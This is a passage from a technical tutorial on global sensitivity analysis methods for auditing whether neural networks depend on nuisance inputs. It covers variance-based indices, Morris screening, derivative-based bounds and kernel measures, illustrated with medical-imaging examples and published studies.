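In the running example, replacing $n$ with $n'$ changes the output by $0.5\,c\,(n' - n)$. The mean square of this change is $0.25 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.5$. Halving it and dividing by the output variance, 1.25, gives 0.2 again. The auditor should also keep the mean square itself, because its square root is in the units of the output. A change of scanner setting typically moves the score by $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, which the auditor can compare with the tolerance.

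One index takes $2N$ runs of the model. Indices for all $d$ inputs take $N(d+1)$ runs if the auditor reuses the original outputs, so twenty inputs with $N = 5{,}000$ take 105,000 runs. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) also describes winding stairs, a scheme that changes the inputs in turn without going back to the original case and needs only $Nd + 1$ runs. When runs are reused, one extreme output can inflate the estimates for many inputs at once. Hoyt and Owen show that this can make the sum of the indices less accurate, but it helps when comparing two inputs because the shared error partly cancels.

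Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating a single index with 10% uncertainty can take about 10,000 runs. That is too many for a simulation that takes an hour per run, so engineers often fit a fast approximation, called an emulator, and analyse that instead. Francom and Nachtsheim found that, for a model of metal strength with ten uncertain parameters, an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave nearly the same indices as two million runs of the model itself. Most trained networks are fast enough to test directly, which avoids adding an emulator's errors to the audit.

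Several other formulas estimate the total index. Puy and colleagues compared eight of them while randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs (3 to 100), the input distributions and the number of runs. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate, both at ranking inputs and at estimating the true values.

*Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) notes that Jansen's estimate is never negative and is zero when the true total index is zero, which is another advantage for nuisance checks. If the model ignores the scanner setting, the two outputs in every pair are identical, so the estimate is exactly zero in any sample. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair with different outputs therefore proves that it depends on the setting. An estimate of zero does not prove that the model ignores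 the setting, since a finite sample can miss the cases in which the setting matters.

### Testing all the nuisances as one group

A model can have dozens of nuisances, and the auditor can treat them as a single input. For a set of inputs $u$, the total group index is

$$T_u = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-u})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $x_{-u}$ stands for all the inputs outside the group. In Jansen's procedure, the auditor redraws every nuisance in the group at once. This takes $2N$ runs whether the group has two members or two hundred.

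The group test can reveal a dependence that is spread too thinly to notice one input at a time. Suppose the output is

$$f = s + 0.1\,(n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_{100}),$$

where all the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Each nuisance has a total index of 0.005, and an auditor who ignored anything below 1% would pass all hundred of them. Their group index is 0.5, so half of the variation in the output comes from things that should not affect it. Effects cannot cancel out of the group index either, because with independent inputs it is at least as large as the total index of any member.

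The group index also compares the nuisances with all the inputs the model is supposed to use, because it equals 1 minus the first-order index of those other inputs taken as a group. In the running example, $s$ and $c$ are both legitimate, and together they explain 80% of the variance. The remaining 20% depends on the scanner setting.

Grouping inputs also relaxes the independence assumption. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that it is enough for the groups to be independent of each other. For example, a hospital's scanners and departments are usually correlated, so the auditor can redraw them as a pair, but the pair must still be independent of the intended inputs.

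If the group index is too large, the auditor can divide the group to find which nuisances are responsible. If only one of 64 nuisances matters, repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates will identify it in six more tests. Iooss and Lemaître list related methods, including group screening and sequential bifurcation, for models with more inputs than the number of runs the analyst can make.

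### Morris screening

Morris screening, published in 1991, is a cheaper way to sort a long list of inputs. The analyst divides the range of each input into a few levels, picks a random starting point on this grid, and moves one input by a fixed step $\Delta$. The resulting change in the output, divided by the step, is called an elementary effect:

$$EE_i = \frac{f(x_i + \Delta,\, x_{-i}) - f(x_i,\, x_{-i})}{\Delta}$$

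The analyst does this for each input in turn and repeats the process from $r$ random starting points, which takes $r(d+1)$ runs. Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10 repetitions. They applied the method to a model of river flooding with eight inputs, using five repetitions and 45 runs. They found that three inputs, including the river's width, had no influence on either the height of the flood or the cost of the dyke, so they fixed those three at their usual values and continued with the other five.

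Morris originally summarized each input by the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects. Like an average gradient, the mean lets positive and negative effects cancel, as they do in the running example, where the elementary effect of $n$ is $0.5c$. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) warns that this cancellation can make an analyst misjudge an input's importance.

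The remedy is to average the absolute values, which *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) credits to Campolongo and colleagues. For the scanner setting, this average is $0.5\,E|c|$, or about 0.4. The standard deviation, 0.5 here, still shows that the effect changes from case to case, but Morris screening does not show whether the change comes from an interaction or from a curved response to the input itself.

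The size of the step also matters. In the saturated model $\mathrm{sigmoid}(10n)$, changing $n$ from −1 to 1 would reveal the dependence that a gradient misses.

Five or ten repetitions are enough to find a nuisance that affects most patients, but they could easily miss one that affects few. The average elementary effect is not a share of the variance, but if the analyst replaces the steps with derivatives and squares them, the average gives an upper bound on the total index.

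### How much neural networks rely on interactions

How much an auditor could miss by using first-order indices depends on how strongly the model's inputs interact. The mean dimension measures this. It is the average number of inputs in a piece of the decomposition, weighted by each piece's share of the variance:

$$\nu(f) = \sum_u |u|\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} T_i$$

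Here $u$ ranges over all nonempty sets of inputs and $|u|$ is the number of inputs in the set. The mean dimension equals the sum of the total indices because a piece involving three inputs, for example, is counted in three total indices. It is 1 for a model that adds up separate effects and $d$ for one that consists entirely of an interaction among all its inputs. The running example has a mean dimension of $1 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.2$. The share of variance from interactions is at most the mean dimension minus 1, since every interaction involves at least two inputs.

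Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. Its 784 input pixels form more than $10^{236}$ possible sets, but computing the mean dimension required only one total index per pixel. They sampled the pixels independently in 13 ways, such as choosing black or white at random or drawing each pixel's value from real images of a given digit.

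For the ten logits, the mean dimension was always between 1.35 and 1.92. At these values, interactions among 100 or more pixels account for less than 1% of the variance. The estimates were higher for the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits, between 2.8 and 36 when the pixel values came from real digits. Hoyt and Owen explain that softmax begins by exponentiating the logits, which turns sums into products. A nuisance input that only adds to a logit can therefore interact with other inputs in its effect on the probability.

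Two of Hoyt and Owen's mean dimension estimates for the probabilities, 936 and 4,109, were impossible because the mean dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs. Both were for the digit 1 on random pixels, where the output hardly varied and the calculation divided by a number close to zero. Sampling pixels independently also produces speckled images that don't look like handwriting, and Hoyt and Owen say that a way around the independence assumption would be valuable. These results also don't rule out a strong effect of brightness, which changes hundreds of pixels together.

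Hahn and colleagues estimated the mean dimension from an existing dataset, by replacing one value in a case with the value from another case picked at random. They checked the method on the Ishigami function, a standard test for sensitivity analysis:

$$g = (1 + 0.1\,x_3^4)\,\sin x_1 + 7 \sin^2 x_2$$

The three inputs are independent and uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Like the scanner setting in the running example, $x_3$ acts only through its interaction with $x_1$, so its first-order index is zero, while its total index is 0.24. The function's true mean dimension is 1.24. A network trained on data from this function had an estimated mean dimension of 1.241, averaged over 20 repetitions. Retraining the network with seven irrelevant inputs added gave a similar result. This shows that the network had learned roughly the right amount of interaction and that the method could measure it, at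 least for a simple function with independent inputs.

They then studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Because pixels are correlated, they described each image by its principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels, and added a layer that converted these back into pixels for the trained network. The mean dimension was 2.97 for the small network LeNet-5, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. It rose during training and then levelled off. Among ResNets, it rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, and changed little in deeper ones.

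These numbers are not comparable with those for the digit network, because Hahn and colleagues used the loss as the output and principal components as the inputs. Principal components are uncorrelated but can still depend on each other. The reported averages for some inner layers of LeNet-5 are also below 1, with a low of 0.79, although a true mean dimension cannot be less than 1. The results are more convincing as a comparison between architectures, and they suggest that first-order indices could miss more in the larger networks.

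### Measures that do not rest on variance

Variance is only one feature of an output's distribution. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (Da Veiga, 2013) proposes comparing the output's whole distribution with its distribution when one input is fixed. Comparing only the means gives the first-order index. One alternative the paper tests is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether cases with similar values of an input also tend to have similar outputs. With suitable measures of similarity, known as characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the input and the output are statistically independent. In the running example, HSIC is positive for the scanner setting because the spread of the scores changes with $n$, even though their average does not.

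HSIC helps when the auditor has a file of inputs and outputs but cannot rerun the model, or when the output is a curve or a list of numbers. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) uses it this way, with a p-value for each input. But statistical independence does not rule out functional dependence. When the output is the product of two fair coin tosses, each scored +1 or -1, HSIC is zero for each coin, while the total index of each is 1. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) defines a total version of HSIC that includes interactions, though *Kernel-based sensitivity analysis for (excursion) sets* (2023) notes that this version requires independent inputs and a special kernel. Ordinary HSIC is also awkward for groups of inputs, because it may not increase when inputs are added to the group, as *A new kernel-based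 approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) notes.

Another such measure, the delta index, is half the average area between the output's usual density curve and its curve with one input fixed. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that it doesn't change under any transformation that preserves the order of the outputs. An auditor of a yes-or-no classifier would therefore get the same delta index from the logit as from the probability, whereas the variance-based indices can differ a great deal. The delta index is also zero for each of the two coins, so an auditor who can rerun the model still needs the total index to check for functional dependence.

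## How are local and global sensitivity related?

A gradient takes one backward pass to compute but describes a single case. The total index describes the whole audit distribution but takes thousands of runs. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure, or DGSM, combines the two approaches. The auditor draws many cases from the audit distribution, computes the slope at each one, squares the slopes and averages them:

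$$\nu_i = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

In the running example, $f = s + 0.5\,n\,c$, the slope with respect to the scanner setting $n$ is $0.5c$. Its average is zero, but the DGSM is 0.25.

In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) trace these measures (DGSMs) to a 1995 conference paper by Sobol' and Gresham. Neural-network researchers arrived at the same idea independently at about the same time. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) point out that a sensitivity score from the neural-network literature is the square root of an estimated DGSM.

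The DGSM suits neural networks because one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs in a case. An audit of 5,000 cases takes 5,000 passes, whether the network has twenty inputs or a million, and each pass takes as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Jansen's estimator takes 105,000 runs for the same 5,000 cases with twenty inputs. The DGSM has less of an advantage for a simulation that doesn't provide derivatives, because the analyst has to change the inputs one at a time.

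### The Poincaré bound

The DGSM is not a share of the output variance, but it limits how large that share can be. The reason is that a function with small slopes cannot vary much. For many distributions of a single input $x$, there is a constant $C$ such that every smooth function $u$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(u(x)\big) \leq C\,E\big[u'(x)^2\big].$$

This is a Poincaré inequality, and the smallest $C$ that works for every $u$ is the Poincaré constant of the distribution. "Smooth" here allows corners but not jumps, so ReLU networks qualify. A yes-or-no decision jumps at its threshold and has zero slope everywhere else, so an auditor has to apply the inequality to the logit or the probability instead.

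To get from this inequality to the total index, we separate the part of the model that involves $x_i$ from the part that does not:

$$f(x) = f_0 + g(x_i, x_{-i}) + h(x_{-i})$$

Here $g$ is the sum of all the pieces of the functional ANOVA decomposition that contain $x_i$, and $h$ is the sum of the others. Since $h$ does not change with $x_i$, the slope of $g$ with respect to $x_i$ is the same as the slope of $f$. Each piece of $g$ also averages to zero over $x_i$, so if we hold the other inputs fixed, the variance of $g$ is just the average of $g^2$. The Poincaré inequality then gives

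$$E\big[g^2 \mid x_{-i}\big] \leq C_i\,E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \,\middle|\, x_{-i}\right].$$

Now we average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes the variance of all the pieces that contain $x_i$, which is $T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The right side becomes $C_i \nu_i$. Dividing by the output variance gives the bound:

$$T_i \leq \frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

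The constant depends only on the distribution of $x_i$. It is $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for a uniform input between $a$ and $b$, and $\sigma^2$ for a normal input with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the scanner setting, the constant is 1, so the bound is $1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2$, which equals the total index.

The two agree because the output is linear in $n$ for any fixed patient, and linear functions attain equality when the input is normal. For a uniform input, half a cosine wave attains equality instead, and the bound for a linear function is $12/\pi^2 \approx 1.22$ times its total index.

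Leaving out the constant can reverse a ranking, because a DGSM depends on the units of the input. Lamboni and colleagues showed this with the model of river flooding. For the height of the overflow, the river's flow rate, in cubic metres per second, had a DGSM of 0.0000013, and the level of the bank, in metres, had a DGSM of 0.84. Yet the flow rate had the largest total index, 0.353, compared with 0.036 for the bank level. Multiplying the DGSMs by their constants ranked the flow rate first.

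### A large DGSM proves little

A small DGSM bound on the total index shows that an input has little influence on the output variance, but an input with a large bound may still have little influence. For example, let $f = 0.01 \sin(1000x)$, with $x$ uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The slope is $10\cos(1000x)$, so the DGSM is 50, but the variance is only 0.00005. If we add $f$ to a signal $s$ with variance 1, the total index of $x$ is about 0.00005 and its bound is about 200.

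Lamboni and colleagues tested the bound on the Morris function, a standard test case with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten matter. They gave the inputs several different distributions, estimated the total indices with 4.4 million runs, and compared them with bounds that took 210,000 runs. These are some of the results:

| Input | Distribution | How it enters the function | Total index | Bound |
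|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | Normal | Straight line | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| X8 | Uniform | Straight line | 0.157 | 0.187 |
| X7 | Uniform | Curve | 0.069 | 0.675 |
| X3 | Exponential | Curve | 0.165 | 7.981 |
| X13 | Exponential | Straight line | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The bound for X2 is exact, as in the running example, and the bound for X8 is about a fifth too high, as expected for a straight line and a uniform input. The bound for X3 is useless because no total index can exceed 1. But the bounds are at most 0.014 for the ten irrelevant inputs and at least 0.029 for the ten relevant ones, so discarding inputs with bounds below 0.02 would remove exactly the irrelevant ones.

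X7 fails because the function transforms it with a curve that is very steep near zero and almost flat elsewhere. (Lamboni and colleagues print the curve as $x/(x+1)$, but the DGSM they report matches $x/(x+0.1)$.) The tenth of the range closest to zero contributes nearly nine-tenths of the average squared slope. Squaring gives the steep slopes there a huge weight, although the output changes only moderately across that part of the range.

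They mainly attribute X3's large bound to its exponential distribution, which they say sometimes produces large values with extreme slopes. The curve seems a better explanation, because it flattens at large values and an exponential input falls in the steep part near zero more often than a uniform one does. X13 has the same distribution without the curve, and its bound remains small.

Changing the scale of an input can also make the bound useless. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give the example of a model that adds two independent standard normal inputs. Each input has a DGSM of 1, a total index of 0.5 and a bound of 0.5. If the analyst replaces each input with its percentile, the total indices stay the same but the DGSMs become infinite, because near the ends of the scale a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a huge change in value. An auditor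 of a model that takes percentiles as inputs may therefore get a better bound by differentiating with respect to the original measurements.

### Inputs with gaps between their values

The bound can fail when an input never takes values between its low and high ranges, making an influential input look unimportant. Suppose $x$ is uniformly distributed over the intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3). The model outputs 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, and rises smoothly in the gap. The gradient is zero at every point in the data, so the DGSM is zero. But the output has a variance of 0.25, all of it due to $x$, so the total index is 1.

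Roustant and colleagues use this example to show that some distributions have no Poincaré inequality, since no finite constant multiplied by zero can give 0.25. For an input with such a distribution, the DGSM can be zero even though the output depends on the input, so it lacks the zero-independence property.

A hospital tag that is either present or absent creates the same problem. Its pixels are dark on some radiographs and bright on others, with slight variation between exposures. A network's diagnosis can stay the same under this slight variation but change when the tag appears. More cases from the same hospital would not help, because none would have a half-visible tag. Saturation has a similar effect, except that the slopes are tiny instead of exactly zero.

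The inequality holds again if a few cases take intermediate values, but its constant is large. Suppose 1% of cases are spread evenly across the gap, where the output rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line. The DGSM is 0.01 and the variance is about 0.248, so the constant must be at least 24.8. If $x$ were uniform over the whole range from 0 to 3, the constant would be 0.91. The DGSM is also hard to estimate reliably. An auditor who measured the slope at 100 random cases would have a 37% chance of drawing none from the gap and reporting a DGSM of zero.

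Replacing the value outright avoids these difficulties. If the tag is present with probability $p$, independently of everything else, then

$$T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(f) = p(1-p)\,E\Big[\big(f(1, x_{-i}) - f(0, x_{-i})\big)^2\Big],$$

where 1 and 0 stand for the tag's presence and absence. The difference between two runs takes the place of the slope, and the relation is an equality instead of a bound. An auditor should therefore check the values a nuisance takes before choosing a method. Gradients suit a brightness that varies continuously, but a tag, a scanner model or a department calls for a swap.

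### Averaging gradients in every direction

Many nuisances change a large number of inputs together, so a separate DGSM for each pixel is not enough. The auditor can instead average the products of all pairs of slopes, which gives a matrix:

$$M = E\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big]$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the slopes for $x_i$ and $x_j$. The diagonal entries are the ordinary DGSMs. For any direction $v$, the average squared slope along $v$ is

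$$v^\top M v = E\big[(D_v f)^2\big],$$

so one matrix gives the DGSM of every combined change in the inputs. In the earlier example of a radiograph with 100,000 pixels, each with a slope of 0.0001, every diagonal entry is 0.00000001. If the slopes are the same for every radiograph, the value for brightness, which changes all the pixels equally, is $10^2 = 100$.

The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. Engineers call the space spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues an active subspace, and they use it to replace a model of many inputs with a model of a few combinations of those inputs. When the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the Poincaré inequality guarantees that the best approximation using only the retained directions has a mean squared error no larger than the sum of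 the discarded eigenvalues. A nuisance that changes the inputs only along discarded directions with tiny eigenvalues therefore has little influence on the output variance.

In machine learning, the same matrix is known as the average gradient outer product. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that training builds it into a network's weights. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$, and $h$ stands for the rest of the network, so that $f(x) = h(Wx)$. The chain rule gives

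$$M = W^\top\,E\big[\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top\big]\,W.$$

If the middle factor were a multiple of the identity matrix, $M$ would be proportional to $W^\top W$, which the paper calls the neural feature matrix. The paper claims that trained networks come close to this proportionality, in deeper layers as well as the first. The correlation between the two matrices was higher in settings where researchers think networks learn features, such as finite-width networks whose weights start near zero.

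The paper argues that this mechanism explains how spurious features and biases emerge in trained networks, because the weights grow along the directions in which the output responds most strongly, whether those directions carry an intended signal or a nuisance that happens to predict the label. The paper also adds the mechanism to kernel machines, which predict by measuring how similar a new case is to the training cases and normally use a fixed measure of similarity. The resulting recursive feature machine fits a predictor, computes $M$, uses it to change the similarity measure, and fits again. If the first predictor responds strongly to a nuisance, differences in that nuisance have more effect on measured similarity in the next round.

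The first-layer weights alone are weaker evidence than $M$ about whether the model depends on a particular nuisance. Large weights on the pixels of a tag show that the first layer responds to the tag, but later layers could cancel the response. $M$ accounts for those layers because it uses the slopes of the final output. However, it averages slopes only at the data, so it can be zero along the direction of a tag that is always fully present or fully absent.

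### Weighted bounds and dependent inputs

The curve that spoiled the bound for X7 was steep only at one end of the input's range. A weighted DGSM reduces the influence of slopes in such places:

$$\nu_{i,w} = E\left[w(x_i)\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, study bounds of this kind, in which both the DGSM and the constant depend on the weight $w$. They use weights because heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values too often to have an ordinary Poincaré constant, and because the ordinary bound may be too loose to be useful for other distributions.

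Their method starts from a function that the analyst expects to resemble the input's effect, and constructs the weight that makes the bound exact for that function. The function must be monotonic (always rising or always falling). For a straight line and a uniform input between 0 and 1, the weight is $x(1-x)/2$ and the constant is 1. The bound would then be exact for a straight-line effect like that of X8. Because the weight falls to zero at the ends of the range, it would also reduce the bound for X7 from 0.675 to roughly 0.14, about twice the total index. When the shape of an effect is unknown, Heredia and colleagues estimate it from data and build the weight from the estimate.

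A weight cannot repair the example with the gap, because any weight multiplied by a slope of zero is still zero.

These bounds assume that every input is independent of every other. Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, extends them to blocks of inputs that may depend on each other, as long as the blocks are mutually independent. For a block of normal inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the bound is

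$$T_{\text{block}} \leq \frac{E\big[\nabla_{\text{block}} f^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{\text{block}} f\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $\nabla_{\text{block}} f$ contains only the slopes for the inputs in the block. The covariance matrix gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary more, just as $\sigma^2$ does for a single normal input.

The new part of the work concerns Liouville distributions, which model positive quantities and generalize the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for proportions that add up to one. Heredia transfers inequalities from these distributions to others with the same copula, which describes how inputs vary together, separately from how each varies alone.

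He tested the bounds on the flood model, with some of its eight inputs paired into dependent blocks. He calculated each bound from only 80 cases and repeated the calculation 100 times. With a Gaussian copula, which gives inputs the same kind of dependence as correlated normal variables, the weighted bounds were tighter than the ordinary ones for every block. The weighted bounds were also close to the total indices, except for the effect of the dyke's height on cost. With a Clayton copula, which makes low values tend to occur together, the bounds for the block containing the flow rate, which relied on the Liouville results, were also loose.

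An auditor could use such a block for several scanner settings that depend on each other, but the block must still be independent of the patient's anatomy and symptoms.

### Global measures around a single case

Global methods can also explain one prediction if the audit distribution consists of altered versions of one input. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, compute first-order and total indices for the regions of a single image. They draw an independent random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for each region and use it to fade the region toward a fixed baseline $\mu$:

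$$X_i = M_i\,x_i + (1 - M_i)\,\mu$$

The method runs the classifier on many masked copies of an image and applies Jansen's estimator to the results. The variance decomposition is valid for these copies because the numbers $M_i$ are independent, even though neighbouring parts of a photograph are not. The method needs no access to the network's internals. Because the masks cover a range of intensities, it can also detect a region whose gradient is zero in the original image.

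The difference between a region's two indices measures its interactions with other regions. In a photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears affected the classifier's output only when an eye was also visible. Covering one region at a time can miss such interactions. For example, if a classifier can recognize a face from either eye, hiding one eye barely changes the score, but hiding both changes it a lot.

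In the running example, the method gives different indices for different patients. For a patient with $s = 1$, $n = 1$ and $c = 2$, fading each value toward zero makes the output $M_s + M_n M_c$. If the masks are uniform, the scanner setting has a first-order index of 0.16 and a total index of 0.21. For a patient with $n = 0$, both of its indices are zero, because fading zero toward zero changes nothing. A black region also gets an index of zero when the baseline is black, as a black pixel does with integrated gradients. The indices are shares of the variance that the masking creates, so they do not measure how much the scores vary across real patients.

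Borgonovo and colleagues connect local and global sensitivity through Shapley values, which divide a total among several contributors. For a move from one case to another, an input's Shapley value is the change in output that the input causes alone, plus an equal share of the change from each interaction it takes part in. They prove that as the move shrinks, the Shapley value divided by the change in the input approaches the partial derivative. For small moves, averaging the square of this ratio over random starting points therefore approximates the DGSM.

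At the global scale, the Shapley value divides the output variance instead. With independent inputs, each input receives the variance of its main effect and an equal share of the variance of each interaction it takes part in. This share lies between the input's first-order index and its total index. For the scanner setting in the running example, it is 0.1, halfway between the first-order index of 0 and the total index of 0.2. The Shapley values add up to the output variance, but the total index suits a nuisance check better. The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to the context $c$, although the whole interaction would disappear if the model ignored the scanner.

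The global Shapley value is also an average of values for individual cases, and Borgonovo and colleagues recommend examining these before averaging them. They call this the "glocal" approach. For each case, the analyst scores every set of inputs by how far knowing those inputs moves the expected output from its overall mean, squares that distance, and divides the total by Shapley's rule. In the running example, this gives the scanner setting

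$$\frac{q^2}{2} + \frac{2sq}{3}, \qquad \text{where } q = 0.5\,n\,c.$$

The average over all patients is 0.125, or 10% of the output variance. The value is 0.5 for a patient with $s = 0$, $n = 1$ and $c = 2$, and it is zero for any patient with $c = 0$. Plotting the value against $c$ would show the auditor that the scanner matters most for patients much older or younger than average.

The value can still be zero for a patient whose score depends on $n$. With $s = 0.75$, $n = 1$ and $c = -2$, the two terms cancel exactly, but changing $n$ from 1 to 0 would raise that patient's score by 1.

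## What can be wrong when measured sensitivity is low?

A nuisance can get a low sensitivity score because the model ignores it or because the measurement missed its effect. We have seen that the first-order index can miss an effect because of interactions, gradients because of saturation, and the DGSM because of a gap between an input's values. Several other causes can mislead an auditor who has calculated the measure correctly, and each needs its own check.

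### Small shares of variance

Suppose a model's output is $f = 10s + n$, where the signal $s$ and the scanner setting $n$ are independent standard normal variables, and the hospital diagnoses a fracture whenever the output is positive. The output variance is 101, and $n$ contributes 1, so its total sensitivity index is about 0.01. Yet redrawing $n$ with $s$ fixed changes the diagnosis in about 4.5% of cases.

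Nearly all of these flips happen to the quarter of patients whose $s$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, where a small push is enough to cross the threshold. For a linear model with normal inputs and a threshold at the mean, the flip rate is

$$\frac{\arccos(1 - T)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2T}}{\pi},$$

where $T$ is the total index of the nuisance. Because of the square root, dividing the index by 100 divides the flip rate by only 10. To keep the flip rate below 1%, the total index would have to be below about 0.0005.

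The auditor can check for this by counting how many decisions change. This takes no extra runs, because Jansen's estimator already produces pairs of outputs whose inputs differ only in the nuisance. The auditor can also compute the total index of the decision, scored as 0 or 1. In this example it is 0.09, nine times the index of the raw output.

### Rare artifacts

Let the output be $f = s + 5b$, where $b$ is 1 for the 0.1% of radiographs that carry an artifact and 0 for the rest. The artifact raises the output by five standard deviations of the signal $s$, but it contributes only $25 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.025$ to the variance, so its total index is about 0.024. If the hospital diagnoses a fracture when the output exceeds 2, it will diagnose one in 2.3% of patients without the artifact and 99.9% of patients with it.

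The total index weights an effect by how often it occurs. This is appropriate for measuring how much of the variation across the hospital comes from the artifact, but the index can be low even when the artifact greatly changes the model's output for the few patients whose radiographs carry it. If the auditor changes the audit distribution so that half of the radiographs carry the artifact, the total index for the same model rises to 0.86.

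The auditor can expose the effect by adding the artifact to ordinary radiographs and recording the change in each output. In this example, the change is always 5. This method works only for artifacts the auditor has thought of. The largest individual changes in a random audit may help the auditor find others.

### Redundant cues

Suppose a radiograph has a hospital tag in one corner and a department tag in another, and the model outputs 1 if either tag is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting one tag doesn't change the output, but deleting both changes it from 1 to 0.

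The auditor should therefore delete all the suspected cues together and then restore each one separately. Here, restoring either tag returns the output to 1, so each is sufficient by itself. Adding a single tag to an untagged radiograph would show the same thing.

Redundancy can also affect the interpretation of experiments on much larger models. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to count body parts and other features in edited pictures, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models often gave the usual number instead of the number shown. To test whether the subject's name prompted these answers, the researchers replaced names like "parrot" with general words like "animal". The answers hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that the bias must come from the visual side.

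But the picture still showed a parrot, so the name was redundant. The experiment shows that the models don't need the name, not that the name has no effect. In another test, the researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, and the models gave the usual number 4.8 percentage points less often. The researchers note that the visible parts can still identify the subject, since a feather suggests a bird. Removing the name and blurring the picture at the same time would better test whether either cue can replace the other.

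### Nuisances that the audit never varied

If an audit uses only radiographs from one machine, the measured sensitivity to the choice of machine is exactly zero, even if the model's output is five standard deviations higher for radiographs from the hospital's other machine.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues added one pixel to each training image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The pixel's position identified the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors when the pixel was present, but its error rate was 73.8% on images without it. In another version, each digit had its own kind of background texture, and pairing digits with textures at random raised the error rate from zero to 87.8%. More test images made the same way as the training images would not have revealed either problem, because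 every digit would still have appeared with its own pixel or texture.

Before measuring sensitivity, the auditor should list the values each nuisance takes in the audit data, both overall and within each class, and compare them with the values that will occur in use. If some are missing from the audit data, the auditor can edit existing images, collect new ones, or search a larger dataset for rare examples.

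Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, developed a way to search for spurious cues. They used an adversarially trained network, whose internal features are easier to visualize, and selected the five features that contributed most to each class. People then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and decided whether it responded to the object itself or to a spurious cue. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious.

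Sorting a class by its spurious features groups the rare examples together, with otters in water at one end of the ranking, for example, and otters on land at the other. A model's accuracy may differ between the two ends, but this shows only an association, because otters on land could be harder to recognize for other reasons. The auditor would still have to change the background and rerun the model to test whether its output depends on the background.

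### Outputs that hide the effect

Suppose a nuisance lowers the model's predicted probability of a fracture from 0.95 to 0.55. An auditor who records only decisions made at a threshold of 0.5 will see no effect, but the change would matter to a hospital that uses the probabilities to decide which patients a radiologist sees first.

Recording only the probabilities can instead hide a changed decision. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is zero when they are identical. It is 0.41 for the change from 0.95 to 0.55 and only 0.0008 for a change from 0.51 to 0.49, although only the second reverses the decision.

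Both effects matter for models that produce text. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions before and after. For 83 questions, the divergence for Qwen3-VL-8B was below 0.05, which Zhang counts as insensitive, but the model's top prediction still changed for two of them. An auditor should compare raw scores, probabilities and decisions, since the same runs produce all three.

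### Averages that hide a subgroup

A common nuisance may affect the model's output for only a few patients. Let $f = s + 2gn$, where $g$ is 1 for the 1% of patients who have a metal implant and 0 for everyone else. The total index of the scanner setting $n$ is 0.04 across the hospital but 0.8 among patients with implants. Calculating the index separately for each subgroup reveals this dependence. A plot of the individual changes in output can also reveal it, because most will be zero and a few will be large.

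Effects in opposite directions can also cancel when the auditor averages accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of 89 models on images with strong and weak spurious cues. All the models did worse overall when the cues were weak, but in some classes models did worse when the cues were strong, because those cues were even more typical of another class. An average over classes would understate how much accuracy varied with the cues. Many of the images responsible for these reversals were mislabeled or showed several objects, so the reversals do not all come from the models.

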